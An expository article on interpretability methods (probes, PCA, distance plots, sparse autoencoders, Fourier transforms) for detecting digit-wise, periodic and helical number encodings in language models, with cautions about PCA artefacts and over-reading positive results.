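# Methods for finding digit-wise, periodic and helical number encodings in language models

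## How a model might encode a number, and what it takes to show it

A large language model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers that it uses for all later computation. When the text contains a number, say 37, some vector inside the model has to distinguish it from 38. Interpretability researchers study what the internal vectors of neural networks encode. Much of the evidence suggests that models often place a number on several circles at once, rather than at a point on a number line. One circle represents its units digit, another whether it is odd or even, and another its place within a hundred. The methods that revealed these circles range from simple plots to interventions on a running model, and it is easy to read too much into a positive result from any of them.

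### From digits to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or strings of digits. For every token in its vocabulary the model has one learned vector, the token embedding, which represents the token before any layer has processed it. From there on, each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step at layer l as

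h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) comes from the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier positions, and m(l) comes from a small feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on each position separately.

How a tokenizer splits digits determines which number encodings there are to study. The standard method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and keeps merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. It ignores place value. Singh and Strouse showed in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that GPT-3's tokenizer ended up with tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, in no clear pattern. Designers of later tokenizers chose how to split digits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, while Mistral 7B and the first two generations of Meta's Llama models have one token per digit. Llama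 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. These choices directly affect arithmetic. When Singh and Strouse used commas to make GPT-3.5 chunk long numbers from the right instead of the left, its accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

Tokenizers also affect what counts as a finding. Llama 3 has a single token for 37, and nothing about that token links it to 47 or to the digits 3 and 7, so any regularity in its embedding was learned in training. Mistral 7B has no embedding for 37. It receives 3 and 7 as separate tokens, so a vector for the whole number can form only in the residual stream at the 7, after attention has brought in the 3. Finding the 3 at that position is therefore significant, whereas finding the 7 shows little because the input token already supplies it.

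Many experiments use only numbers that fit in one token, which limits the range they can test. Kantamneni and Tegmark report this range as 0 to 361 for GPT-J and 0 to 557 for Pythia-6.9B, two open models that researchers often use for this work.

### Four candidate encodings

Here e(n) denotes the vector that a model assigns to the integer n. A pattern in these vectors has period T if it repeats every T integers. The residue n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T, so 37 mod 10 is 7.

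The simplest candidate is a value on a line:

e(n) = c + f(n)·v

where c and v are fixed vectors and f(n) is either n itself or its logarithm. On a uniform line 37 is as far from 38 as 3 is from 4. On a logarithmic line 37 sits at log₂ 37 ≈ 5.21, and 38 is only 0.04 further along, about a tenth of the gap between 3 and 4. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, found spacing of this compressed kind in several models. In Llama 3.1 8B, though, even the order of the numbers along their line was poor, with a rank correlation of 0.41 against 0.93 or more in the five other models.

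A model could instead keep a separate lookup table for each digit position:

e(n) = U[units] + V[tens] + W[hundreds]

The tables U, V and W, for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, each hold ten unrelated vectors, and 37 becomes U[7] + V[3] + W[0]. This code is exact, but it doesn't encode size, so nothing in it makes 37 closer to 38 than to 31.

Circles come in with the circle map, the function that sends n to (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T). That is a point on the unit circle at an angle of 360° × n/T, and all numbers with the same residue mod T land on the same point. One circle of period 10 gives the units digit and nothing else, so a useful code needs several:

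e(n) = c + the sum over periods T of P_T · (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

where the matrix P_T places the circle of period T somewhere in the model's vector space. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the number 37 and two of its relatives get these positions:

| Period T | 37 mod T | Angle of 37 | Point for 37 | Angle of 38 | Angle of 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 216° | 144° |
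| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | (−0.68, 0.73) | 136.8° | 169.2° |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but 36° apart on the circle of period 10. Noise that makes 37 hard to tell from 36 or 38 on the period-100 circle therefore leaves the units digit readable on the period-10 circle. Levy and Geva (2024) make a similar case for storing digits separately in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. An error of 1% turns 120 into 121 on a number line, but is too small to change any digit when each is stored separately. The four circles cannot distinguish 137 from 37, because both numbers fall on the same point of each circle.

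Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a curve that removes this ambiguity by putting the line back in. Their generalized helix is

e(n) = C · B(n), with B(n) = [n, cos 2πn/T₁, sin 2πn/T₁, …, cos 2πn/Tₖ, sin 2πn/Tₖ]

where C is a matrix of coefficients. With one circle it is an ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase: for T = 10, 47 stands directly above 37, one turn up. With more circles, all of them share the one linear term. For the four periods above, B(37) is [37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73]. The 0 is there for every n, because the circle of period 2 has only two points on it and both have a sine of zero. The entries for 137 differ only in the first place.

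The four candidates overlap, so they are hard to tell apart. Apart from a constant, any pattern of period 10 is a sum of its harmonics, which are waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. A lookup table for the units digit is such a pattern, so it can produce periods 10, 5 and 2 even if its ten vectors don't form a circle. A digit code can also be circular, in which case the tens digit of 37 would sit at 108°, three tenths of the way round. This closely resembles the circle of period 100, but the tens-digit angle stays at 108° from 30 to 39 and jumps to 144° at 40, while the angle on the circle of period 100 increases by 3.6° at every step.

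### Why researchers looked past the line

There was respectable evidence that models encode numbers along a line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B a set of 9,000 addition questions. The two addends in each question had the same number of digits, from 2 to 10, with 1,000 questions for each length. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to the residual stream at a number's last digit. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. They fitted the probes with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, using 80% of the questions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

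The fit was to log₂ of the number, because the raw values range so widely that fitting them directly could go badly wrong. So "linearly" in the title describes the step from the vector to the logarithm. This has caused some confusion. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts the result with that of AlQuabeh and colleagues, treating the first as linear spacing and the second as logarithmic. But a good linear fit to log₂ n is hardly evidence against logarithmic spacing.

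The linear probe's predictions correlated highly with the true numbers at every layer, and a nonlinear probe with 256 hidden units did no better. But at every layer, the linear probe came within 1% of the number less than half the time. A prediction within 1% of 37 rounds to 37, but a prediction within 1% of a ten-digit number can be off by ten million or more, so exact predictions must have been even rarer.

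A high correlation is too coarse a measure to show whether a model encodes a number's units digit. Numbers of 2 to 10 digits differ so much in length that, if they are spread evenly within each length, the digit count alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in log₂ n. A probe that had picked up only length, which is just the number of tokens in a model with one token per digit, would have scored very well. Something close to this happened in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where the predictions for numbers of the same length fell into horizontal bands. By layer 10, the predictions followed the values far more closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with the same digit count as the addends, and these did worse than the probes for the addends themselves. The models therefore encode more about a number's size than its length.

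*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for embeddings from several major providers. Linear models that reconstructed the numbers from the embeddings accounted for at least 95% of the variance in their values, but principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. A value can therefore be easy to read from a vector even when most of the vector's variation comes from something else.

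But the models need the units digit to add exactly. Mistral 7B answered most four-digit additions correctly, which would have been impossible if it encoded the addends only to within a percent or two. Zhu and colleagues left open whether the encoding was imprecise or just too nonlinear for their probes to capture. Levy and Geva took the low accuracy as a sign that a line alone could not explain exact arithmetic, especially since wrong answers often have one wrong digit instead of being slightly too large or too small.

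Later work supports their main point. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built probes from sine waves and tested them on held-out numbers below 1,000. The probes recovered the exact number more than 80% of the time in all but two cases, and more than 90% in most, so the vectors clearly contain the exact value for numbers of this size. The accuracies are not directly comparable with those in the linear-probe study, which used different models and a different range of numbers.

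### Four claims, and the gaps between them

Research on number encodings makes four claims that are easy to confuse: that a periodic pattern is present in the vectors, that a number's residue can be decoded from them, that a given curve describes the encoding, and that the model uses the encoding. Each of the first three can be true even if the next is false.

Data can have a periodic pattern even when a number's residue, such as its units digit, can't be decoded from it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found clear periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a list of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in text, with no model involved. A classifier that sees only a number's count guesses its units digit no better than chance. They found the same failure in a trained LSTM (an older, recurrent network), even though its embeddings have a stronger period-10 pattern than those of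 a comparable transformer.

A residue can be decodable without lying on any particular curve. Suppose the lookup table for the units digit holds ten vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another. A classifier can then decode n mod 10 perfectly, but the digits have no circular order, because the vector for 7 is as far from the vector for 8 as it is from the vector for 2. The classifier's success therefore does not show that the model stores digits on a circle.

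Showing that a model uses an encoding takes further evidence, because a curve can describe the vectors well at a place where no later computation depends on them. Zhu and colleagues could read an addend's value at every token after it, including ordinary words. They then used activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run of a model with another vector and measures the change in output. The replacement came from a run in which the first addend was 9999. In the early layers, patching the number's own digits changed the answer a great deal, but patching the words hardly changed it, even though the value was just as present there.

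Cacioli reports that logarithmic spacing was clearest in the later layers, but pushing the vectors along the direction of magnitude there changed the model's comparisons only 1.2 times as much as pushing them in a random direction. In early layers, where the spacing was weakest, the ratio was 4.1. The intervention was linear, so the later layers might still use magnitude in a way that it could not disturb.

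Successful interventions also need careful interpretation. When Zhu and colleagues added their probe's direction to the residual stream of Mistral 7B in layers 14 to 19, the answer to a four-digit addition increased in 73% of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result is good evidence that the direction pushes the output upward but rather weak evidence that the model adds by moving along a line.

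## Principal component analysis and distance plots

Researchers looking for structure in number vectors usually begin with a plot, and the standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which needs no labels and no guess about the period. But PCA also produces waves from data that contain no oscillation, and these waves look like arches and circles when plotted against each other. A plot of the distances between pairs of number vectors doesn't have this fault, so it is a useful check on PCA.

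### From a matrix to a plot

PCA starts from a matrix X with one row per number and one column per coordinate of the model's vectors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the average row from every row, so that the cloud of points has its centre at the origin.
2. Find the direction along which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and carry on in the same way for further components.
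4. Record each number's position along each component (its score), and plot the scores against n or against each other.

These scores depend only on how similar each pair of numbers is, as measured by the dot product of their centred vectors. Let G = XXᵀ after centring X, so that G(i, j) is the dot product of the vectors for i and j. Each unit eigenvector of G times the square root of its eigenvalue gives the scores for one component, and the eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that component.

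A distance plot displays these similarities directly. It is a grid with a row and a column for each number, and the colour of each cell gives the distance between two vectors:

‖x(i) − x(j)‖² = G(i, i) + G(j, j) − 2G(i, j)

A cosine similarity plot uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors instead, which ignores their lengths.

For the numbers 0 to 99, three simple encodings would give the following results. The lag is the difference between the two numbers.

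| Encoding | Distance at lag 1 | Lag 5 | Lag 9 | Lag 10 | Components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform line, spacing 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | one |
| Circle of period 10, radius 1 | 0.62 | 2 | 0.62 | 0 | two, with equal variance |
| Units-digit lookup table, ten unit vectors at right angles | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | nine, with equal variance |

Both the circle and the lookup table produce stripes every ten numbers in a distance plot. They differ between the stripes, where the circle's distances rise and fall while the table's stay flat. PCA is less helpful for telling them apart, because the table's nine components have equal variance. The choice of axes among them is therefore arbitrary, and some choices would display the ten digits as a perfect circle.

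### Numbers in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark made both kinds of plot from the residual stream after GPT-J's first layer (layer 0). Over the numbers 0 to 99, the first component was nearly linear in n. Over 0 to 360, it had a sharp break at 100. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and limited most of their study to numbers below 100. The break could also come from a part of the vector that encodes only the number of digits, because a large offset between two groups of rows will dominate the first component whatever the structure within each group.

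The distance and cosine similarity plots for the numbers 0 to 99 had a period of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark also plotted the distance between a and a + δ as δ grew. For a from 0 to 9, the distance grew linearly. Over the whole range it kept growing, but more slowly than δ. A uniform line alone can't explain this slowdown. On a circle of period 100, the distance would start to fall once δ passed 50, so circles alone can't explain the continued growth either. GPT-J's vectors therefore contain both a repeating part and a part that encodes the number's size. The period of 10 doesn't show whether the repeating part is a circle or a lookup table for the units digit.

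### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

A researcher studying numbers knows in advance which rows to put in the matrix. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) developed a search that doesn't need this knowledge. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's hidden vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If the dictionary used only two entries to span the plane of a circle, both would have to be active for almost every point on it. Because training penalises active entries, the dictionary is likely to end up with many entries for the same plane, and neighbouring ones will point in similar directions.

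Engels and colleagues linked any two dictionary entries whose cosine similarity was above a threshold, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also tried spectral clustering. For each cluster, they rebuilt the hidden vectors from that cluster's entries alone, dropped the vectors for which none of those entries was active, and ran PCA on the rest.

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, the days and the months did too. The circles were usually in the plane of components 2 and 3. The first component was a kind of intensity that set the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

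Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 GPT-2 clusters automatically. A cluster scored well if its points in a plane didn't reduce to two independent coordinates and didn't bunch along a single line. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking is more a test of the scores than a blind discovery. Combining the scores differently dropped the months cluster to 105th.

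The calendar order is unlikely to be an accident. Seven points placed at random around a circle would follow the order of the week, in one direction or the other, once in 360 times. Twelve points would follow the order of the months about once in 20 million times. But the circular order is weak evidence that a model can do calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Guessing among the valid answers would get about 7 and 12 right. Mistral 7B, which has the same kind of circles, got 31 and 125.

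Readers may also infer from a circle on a plot that the points between the days mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" on a given day moved the vector towards the previous day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with explicit clock times. The times moved the vectors by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. An interpolated point halfway between 37 and 38 may likewise have no meaning.

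The circular arrangement of 20th-century years is surprising because 1900 and 1999 are far apart in time. The circle may be an artifact of PCA itself.

### Waves from data with no oscillation

Suppose that the similarity of two items depends only on the lag between them, so that G(i, j) = C(i − j), with C(s) = C(−s). To see what PCA does with such data, apply G to a cosine wave of frequency ω, writing j = i + s:

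Σⱼ C(i − j) cos ωj = Σₛ C(s) cos ω(i + s) = cos ωi · Σₛ C(s) cos ωs − sin ωi · Σₛ C(s) sin ωs

The last sum is zero because the terms for s and −s cancel. That leaves the original cosine multiplied by λ = Σₛ C(s) cos ωs, so the cosine is an eigenvector of G. A sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector, with the same λ. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) connects principal components and Fourier transforms in a similar way for lattices in physics.

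The cancellation requires every item to have the same set of lags to the other items. This is true on a ring of N items, provided the wave completes a whole number of cycles around the ring. The components therefore come in sine and cosine pairs with equal variance. If similarity fades smoothly with distance, the pair with the lowest frequency comes first, and plotting its two components against each other gives a circle.

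On an open line, the items near the ends have neighbours on only one side. The components are still waves, but their frequencies shift to fit the ends. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the exact frequencies and variances for similarity that fades exponentially. When it fades by a factor of e (about 2.7) over half the length of the line or ring, their formulas give these values for long sequences:

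| Component | Line: cycles | Line: share of variance | Ring: cycles | Ring: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 45% | 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 20% | 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9% | 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.02 | 6% | 2 | 8% |

On the line, the first component rises over most of the range and the second is U-shaped, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. If the ends curl in far enough, the arch looks like a circle with a gap. A smooth line is enough to produce a shape like the U that Engels and colleagues mention, which Hanna and colleagues had found for numbers between 0 and 100 and which had no causal role in the model.

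These waves also make the GPT-J results harder to interpret. If similarity fades very slowly, the first component on a line approaches half a sine wave, which has a squared correlation of 0.986 with a straight line. A first component that looks linear could therefore belong to a curve. The second component makes about one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, so it resembles a wave of period 100. Finding such a wave among the leading components is very weak evidence for a circle of period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark were also wary of slow waves, and they included this period in their model partly because numbers are written in base 10.

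Linear probes don't resolve the ambiguity, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can recover an item's position from the first r wave components, with a squared error that shrinks roughly as 1/r.

Neuroscientists have had trouble with these artefacts for some time. Shinn (2023) named them in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that oscillating components arise when signals are smooth in time or space, and when short signals are shifted relative to one another.

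*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* includes a toy example of the effect of shifts. Many neurons share one bell-shaped response z(t), but each has a small random delay τ. The response of neuron i is then approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where aᵢ is the strength of its response. The delays add a component in the shape of the derivative z′, which goes up and then down although no neuron oscillates. The same thing could happen with number vectors if each coordinate responded most strongly to a slightly different magnitude.

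Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, took up this objection in a study of small networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The leading components of the networks' embeddings formed a helix. One of their two reasons for thinking the components were meaningful was that the predictions remained nearly as good when they kept only a few leading components and set the rest to zero. This shows that the leading components contain information the network needs, but a smooth arch that encoded size could pass the same test.

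Their other reason was that the patterns differed from those expected of noise. Each component of a phantom wave pattern has a different frequency, and slower waves explain more variance. The first two components of the proton embeddings separated even from odd numbers. Alternating between even and odd is the fastest wave possible on the integers, so if smoothness were the cause, it would explain the least variance. I find this convincing for parity, especially since the standard formula for nuclear binding energy includes a parity term. But the slow turns of the helix need a separate argument, because a smooth line can produce them.

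### A circle that text statistics explain

For the months, "phantom" would be the wrong word. December really does sit next to January, and ordinary text reflects this. Karkada and colleagues traced the months' circle to such text statistics, using word embedding models, which learn only from how often words occur near each other. The embeddings in these models reproduce the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with entries

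M(i, j) ≈ log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. If M for two months depends only on the time between them, the derivation for a ring applies, with M in place of G, and the months must form a circle. Wikipedia text came close to meeting this condition. The predicted curves matched both word embeddings and the internal vectors of a large language model. Historical years, which have a beginning and an end, formed an open loop instead.

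In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months stayed in the right order around a circle even after Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. They left out "May", which has other meanings. The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for instance, occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

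So a model's vectors can really form a circle even if none of its calculations ever required one. This would explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic.

The theory's implications for digits are less clear. Karkada and colleagues treat number lines as open, which predicts an arch. The same mathematics would produce a circle of period 10 only if numbers with the same last digit had more similar co-occurrences than their distance suggests. Prices and round numbers might have this effect, but the experiments covered time and geography, not integers. The periodic word counts that Fu and colleagues found don't establish this similarity, since M largely removes the effect of how often each word occurs.

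### Controls for periodicity

One control for a circular encoding of the units digit is to check whether 9 lies next to 0. Suppose a researcher averages the vectors of all numbers below 100 that share a units digit, which gives ten means. Even a plain number line puts these means in order, because the numbers ending in 0 average 45, those ending in 1 average 46, and so on up to 54. The order is therefore no evidence of a circle. But on a line the means for 9 and 0 are nine steps apart, while on a circle they are as close as those for 4 and 5. If the vectors combine a line with a circle, the researcher should first subtract the best linear fit in the number n from every coordinate, because the linear part would otherwise separate 9 from 0.

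This control is much weaker for period 100, because the numbers 0 to 99 complete only one cycle and, in GPT-J, the break at 100 interferes with a second cycle.

Equal variance in the first two components is another sign of a ring. In the example above, these components had 45% and 20% of the variance on the line, and 29% each on the ring. Real circles are less regular. The weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B are unevenly spaced, for example, so the variances will rarely match exactly. Two unrelated components can also have similar variances by chance, so a match is stronger evidence if both components have the same frequency and one is a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Period 2 is an exception because it has no sine part to pair with. A lookup table with ten perpendicular vectors also has components with equal variance, but it has nine of them, while a circle has two.

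The order of the frequencies is a better guide for the units digit. If similarity fades with distance as in the example, a wave with ten cycles across the range would be about the 20th component on the line, with 0.2% of the variance. A wave of period 10 that ranks far above this, ahead of many slower waves, can't come from that kind of smoothness. The distance plot is a direct check because it shows the similarities PCA uses to build its waves. If similarity only fades with distance, the plot has no stripes. GPT-J's plots have stripes, so its period of 10 is in the vectors and isn't a product of PCA.

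Researchers often compare a result with the result after shuffling the order of the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for their helix, and the fit to shuffled numbers had no causal effect on the model's answers. This is good evidence that the helix is not flexible enough to fit any arbitrary ordering. But shuffling is a weak null for periodicity. It leaves the principal components and their variances unchanged, since the matrix still has the same rows, and only scrambles the plot of scores against n. This destroys smoothness along with any periodicity, so a line or an arch passes the test as easily as a circle does.

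Smooth surrogate data without a period make a better comparison. A researcher could build them as follows:

1. Measure the average similarity of the real vectors at each lag.
2. Fit a steadily declining curve to these averages, such as an exponential, which leaves out any bumps at 10, 20 and 30.
3. Generate random vectors, one per number, whose similarities follow the fitted curve.
4. Run the same PCA on them, including any search for the clearest plane, and repeat this many times.

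The surrogates will contain arches and slow waves, as the exact solution for the open line predicts. A pattern counts as evidence of a period only if it is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the surrogates. If the range crosses 100, the surrogates for GPT-J should include the break there, because a sudden jump also changes the components. Even after a positive result, the researcher still needs the distances at lags 1 to 9 to distinguish a circle from a lookup table.

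### Structure below the leading components

PCA can also miss a circle, because it ranks directions by variance and the largest source of variance may be unrelated to the circle. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. The first component mostly encoded the time, with 99% of its variance between hours. The ring of weekdays was in components 2 and 3, where 96% of the variance was between days, so a plot of the first two components would have shown the ring edge-on.

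Principal components can explain a high share of the variance without revealing the shape of the data, because explained variance measures only spread. Dyer and Kording give three data sets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur.

In *Beyond Explained Variance*, Marchetti (2026) argues that PCA hid a ring in measurements of 88 fossil teeth, even though the first two components accounted for about 94% of the variance. The evidence is fairly weak because the ring was clear only with cosine distance, which ignores how far each point is from the origin. If a centred cloud lies close to a plane and surrounds the origin, ignoring that distance turns it into a ring, whatever its original shape. The same can happen with number vectors, so a circle found with cosine similarity should be checked against Euclidean distances.

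A plot of the leading principal components is more likely to miss the units digit than any other part of a number. In the curve that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J, circles with shorter periods generally had smaller radii. Magnitude and other slow variation can therefore fill the first few components, leaving a circle of period 10 in later ones. Searching for that circle by eye means inspecting many pairs of components, and the more pairs a researcher inspects, the more likely it is that one will look circular by chance.

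## Fourier transforms of embeddings and activations

A discrete Fourier transform separates the variation in the vectors by period, so it can find a units-digit circle that PCA leaves among its later components. Most reports that language models encode numbers with periods of 2, 5 and 10 use this method. But the resulting spectrum is easy to misread, because it depends on how many numbers the researcher includes, and because digit codes and slow trends also produce peaks.

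### From number vectors to a spectrum

With the vectors e(0), e(1), …, e(N−1) in numerical order, each coordinate is a sequence of N values. The transform measures how strongly each sequence matches waves of different frequencies. Fu and colleagues define it as

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σₙ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), with ν = k/N and k = 0, 1, …, N−1

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so F(ν) holds one complex number for each coordinate. Its size gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the wave's starting point. The whole number k, known as the bin, counts the cycles that the wave completes over the range. Fourier power adds up the squared sizes over all coordinates:

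‖F(ν)‖² = Σⱼ |Fⱼ(ν)|²

The frequency ν is in cycles per integer, so the period is 1/ν, or N/k for bin k of N numbers. With 1,000 numbers, bin 100 has a period of 10, bin 200 a period of 5 and bin 500 a period of 2. The available periods get farther apart as they get longer. The periods closest to 10 are 9.9 and 10.1, but the three longest are 333, 500 and 1,000.

For real-valued vectors, the frequencies above 1/2 mirror those below, so plots usually show only the lower half. The bin at exactly 1/2 has no mirror image, so in these plots a wave of period 2 has twice the power of any other wave with the same variance.

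Fu and colleagues divide the power at each frequency by the median over all frequencies, which makes models with longer and shorter embeddings comparable. A few tall peaks hardly affect the median. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead average the sizes |Fⱼ(ν)| over GPT-J's 4,096 coordinates, without squaring them. This average depends on how the wave is spread over the coordinates, and would be 64 times smaller for a wave confined to one coordinate than for one with the same total power spread evenly over all of them. Summed power doesn't depend on the spread, since rotating the vector space leaves it unchanged.

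### Addition modulo 113

An influential early use of the method was in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which analysed a one-layer transformer trained to compute a + b mod 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but began to answer the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

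They transformed the embeddings over the 113 input numbers and found components of appreciable size at only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies. They also transformed the matrix that maps the network's 512 MLP neurons to its logits (the scores for the 113 possible answers), this time over the answers. This matrix had only five of the six frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Later parts of the network made no significant use of the sixth. They then transformed the logits over both inputs at once and found 20 sizeable components, all products of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies.

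These frequencies suggested an algorithm. For each one, with w = 2πk/113, the embeddings supply the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and the network combines them:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

A matching identity gives sin w(a+b). The score for each candidate answer c is then a weighted sum of cos w(a+b−c) over the five frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 of the maximum. At k = 35 the same answer gets −0.990, so the sum of the two terms is well below its maximum.

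A weighted sum of this form explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the network's loss (its prediction error), while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The evidence that the network computed with a few frequencies therefore comes from the weights and these removal experiments as well as the spectra.

The task also suited the method unusually well because its numbers have properties that integers in ordinary text lack. Numbers modulo 113 lie on a ring, with 112 next to 0, so every wave that fits the task completes a whole number of cycles. Because 113 is prime, no whole-number period between 1 and 113 divides it evenly.

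The choice of frequencies was largely arbitrary. Four networks trained from other random starting points had three or four key frequencies each, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one and 2, 9, 19 and 31 in another. Networks can also solve the task with more frequencies. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer MLPs trained on modular addition learned every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113.

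A spectrum also depends on the order in which the numbers are listed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier studies had found power at all frequencies and no clear algorithm. Every nonzero residue modulo a prime is a power of a single base, and multiplying two residues adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A Fourier transform over the residues in this order gave a sparse spectrum, and the networks turned out to multiply by adding exponents. So a spectrum without peaks rules out regular waves in n, but not waves in some other function of n, such as its logarithm.

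### GPT-2-XL and pretrained embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended the method to pretrained language models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions with numbers up to 260, so every answer was at most 520 and fit in a single token. The model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

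The Fourier transform of the token embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520 had unusually large peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Embeddings from other pretrained models had similar peaks.

They then transformed the output of each attention and MLP module. Multiplying a module's output by the model's output matrix gives that module's contribution to the score of every candidate answer from 0 to 520. The number index in this transform refers to these candidates, so the result shows which answers' scores the module raises, not how the model encodes the two numbers in the question.

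For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP in layer 33 had its largest component at period 2 and favoured even answers. The attention module in layer 40 had its largest components at periods 5 and 10. The last 15 layers, averaged over the test set, had peaks near periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLPs also had strong components at low frequencies, which the attention modules lacked.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that low frequencies give the approximate size of the answer and high frequencies give its residues. They counted frequencies from bin 50 up as high, which means periods of 10.4 or less. The arithmetic supports these two roles. A cosine of period 520 that peaks at 108 still has 99.99% of its maximum at 107 and 109, so it can't pick out the exact answer. A cosine of period 10 falls to 81% one step away, but it also peaks at 98 and 118. Adding the five largest components of the final logits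 was enough to identify 108. Zhou and colleagues also tested the two roles by filtering frequencies out of the modules' outputs.

GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same questions reached 94.44% accuracy, but neither its embeddings nor its logits had high-frequency peaks. Neither the transform nor the addition task is therefore enough to produce these peaks, and the ones in the fine-tuned model must come from pretraining. Fu and colleagues later found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined, though such peaks also occur in counts of how often each number appears in text.

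The studies transformed different objects, so similar peaks support different claims:

| Study | Object | Transform runs over | Main periods or frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Embeddings | 113 inputs | 6 of 56 frequencies |
| Nanda and colleagues | Map from neurons to logits | 113 answers | 5 of 56 frequencies |
| Zhou and colleagues | Embeddings of GPT-2-XL | 521 numbers | 2, 2.5, 5, 10 |
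| Zhou and colleagues | Module contributions to logits | 521 candidate answers | 2, 2.5, 5, 10, plus low frequencies in MLPs |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J's residual stream after its first layer | 360 numbers | 2, 5, 10, plus low frequencies |
| Fu and colleagues | Embeddings of many models | 1,000 numbers | 2, 5, 10 |

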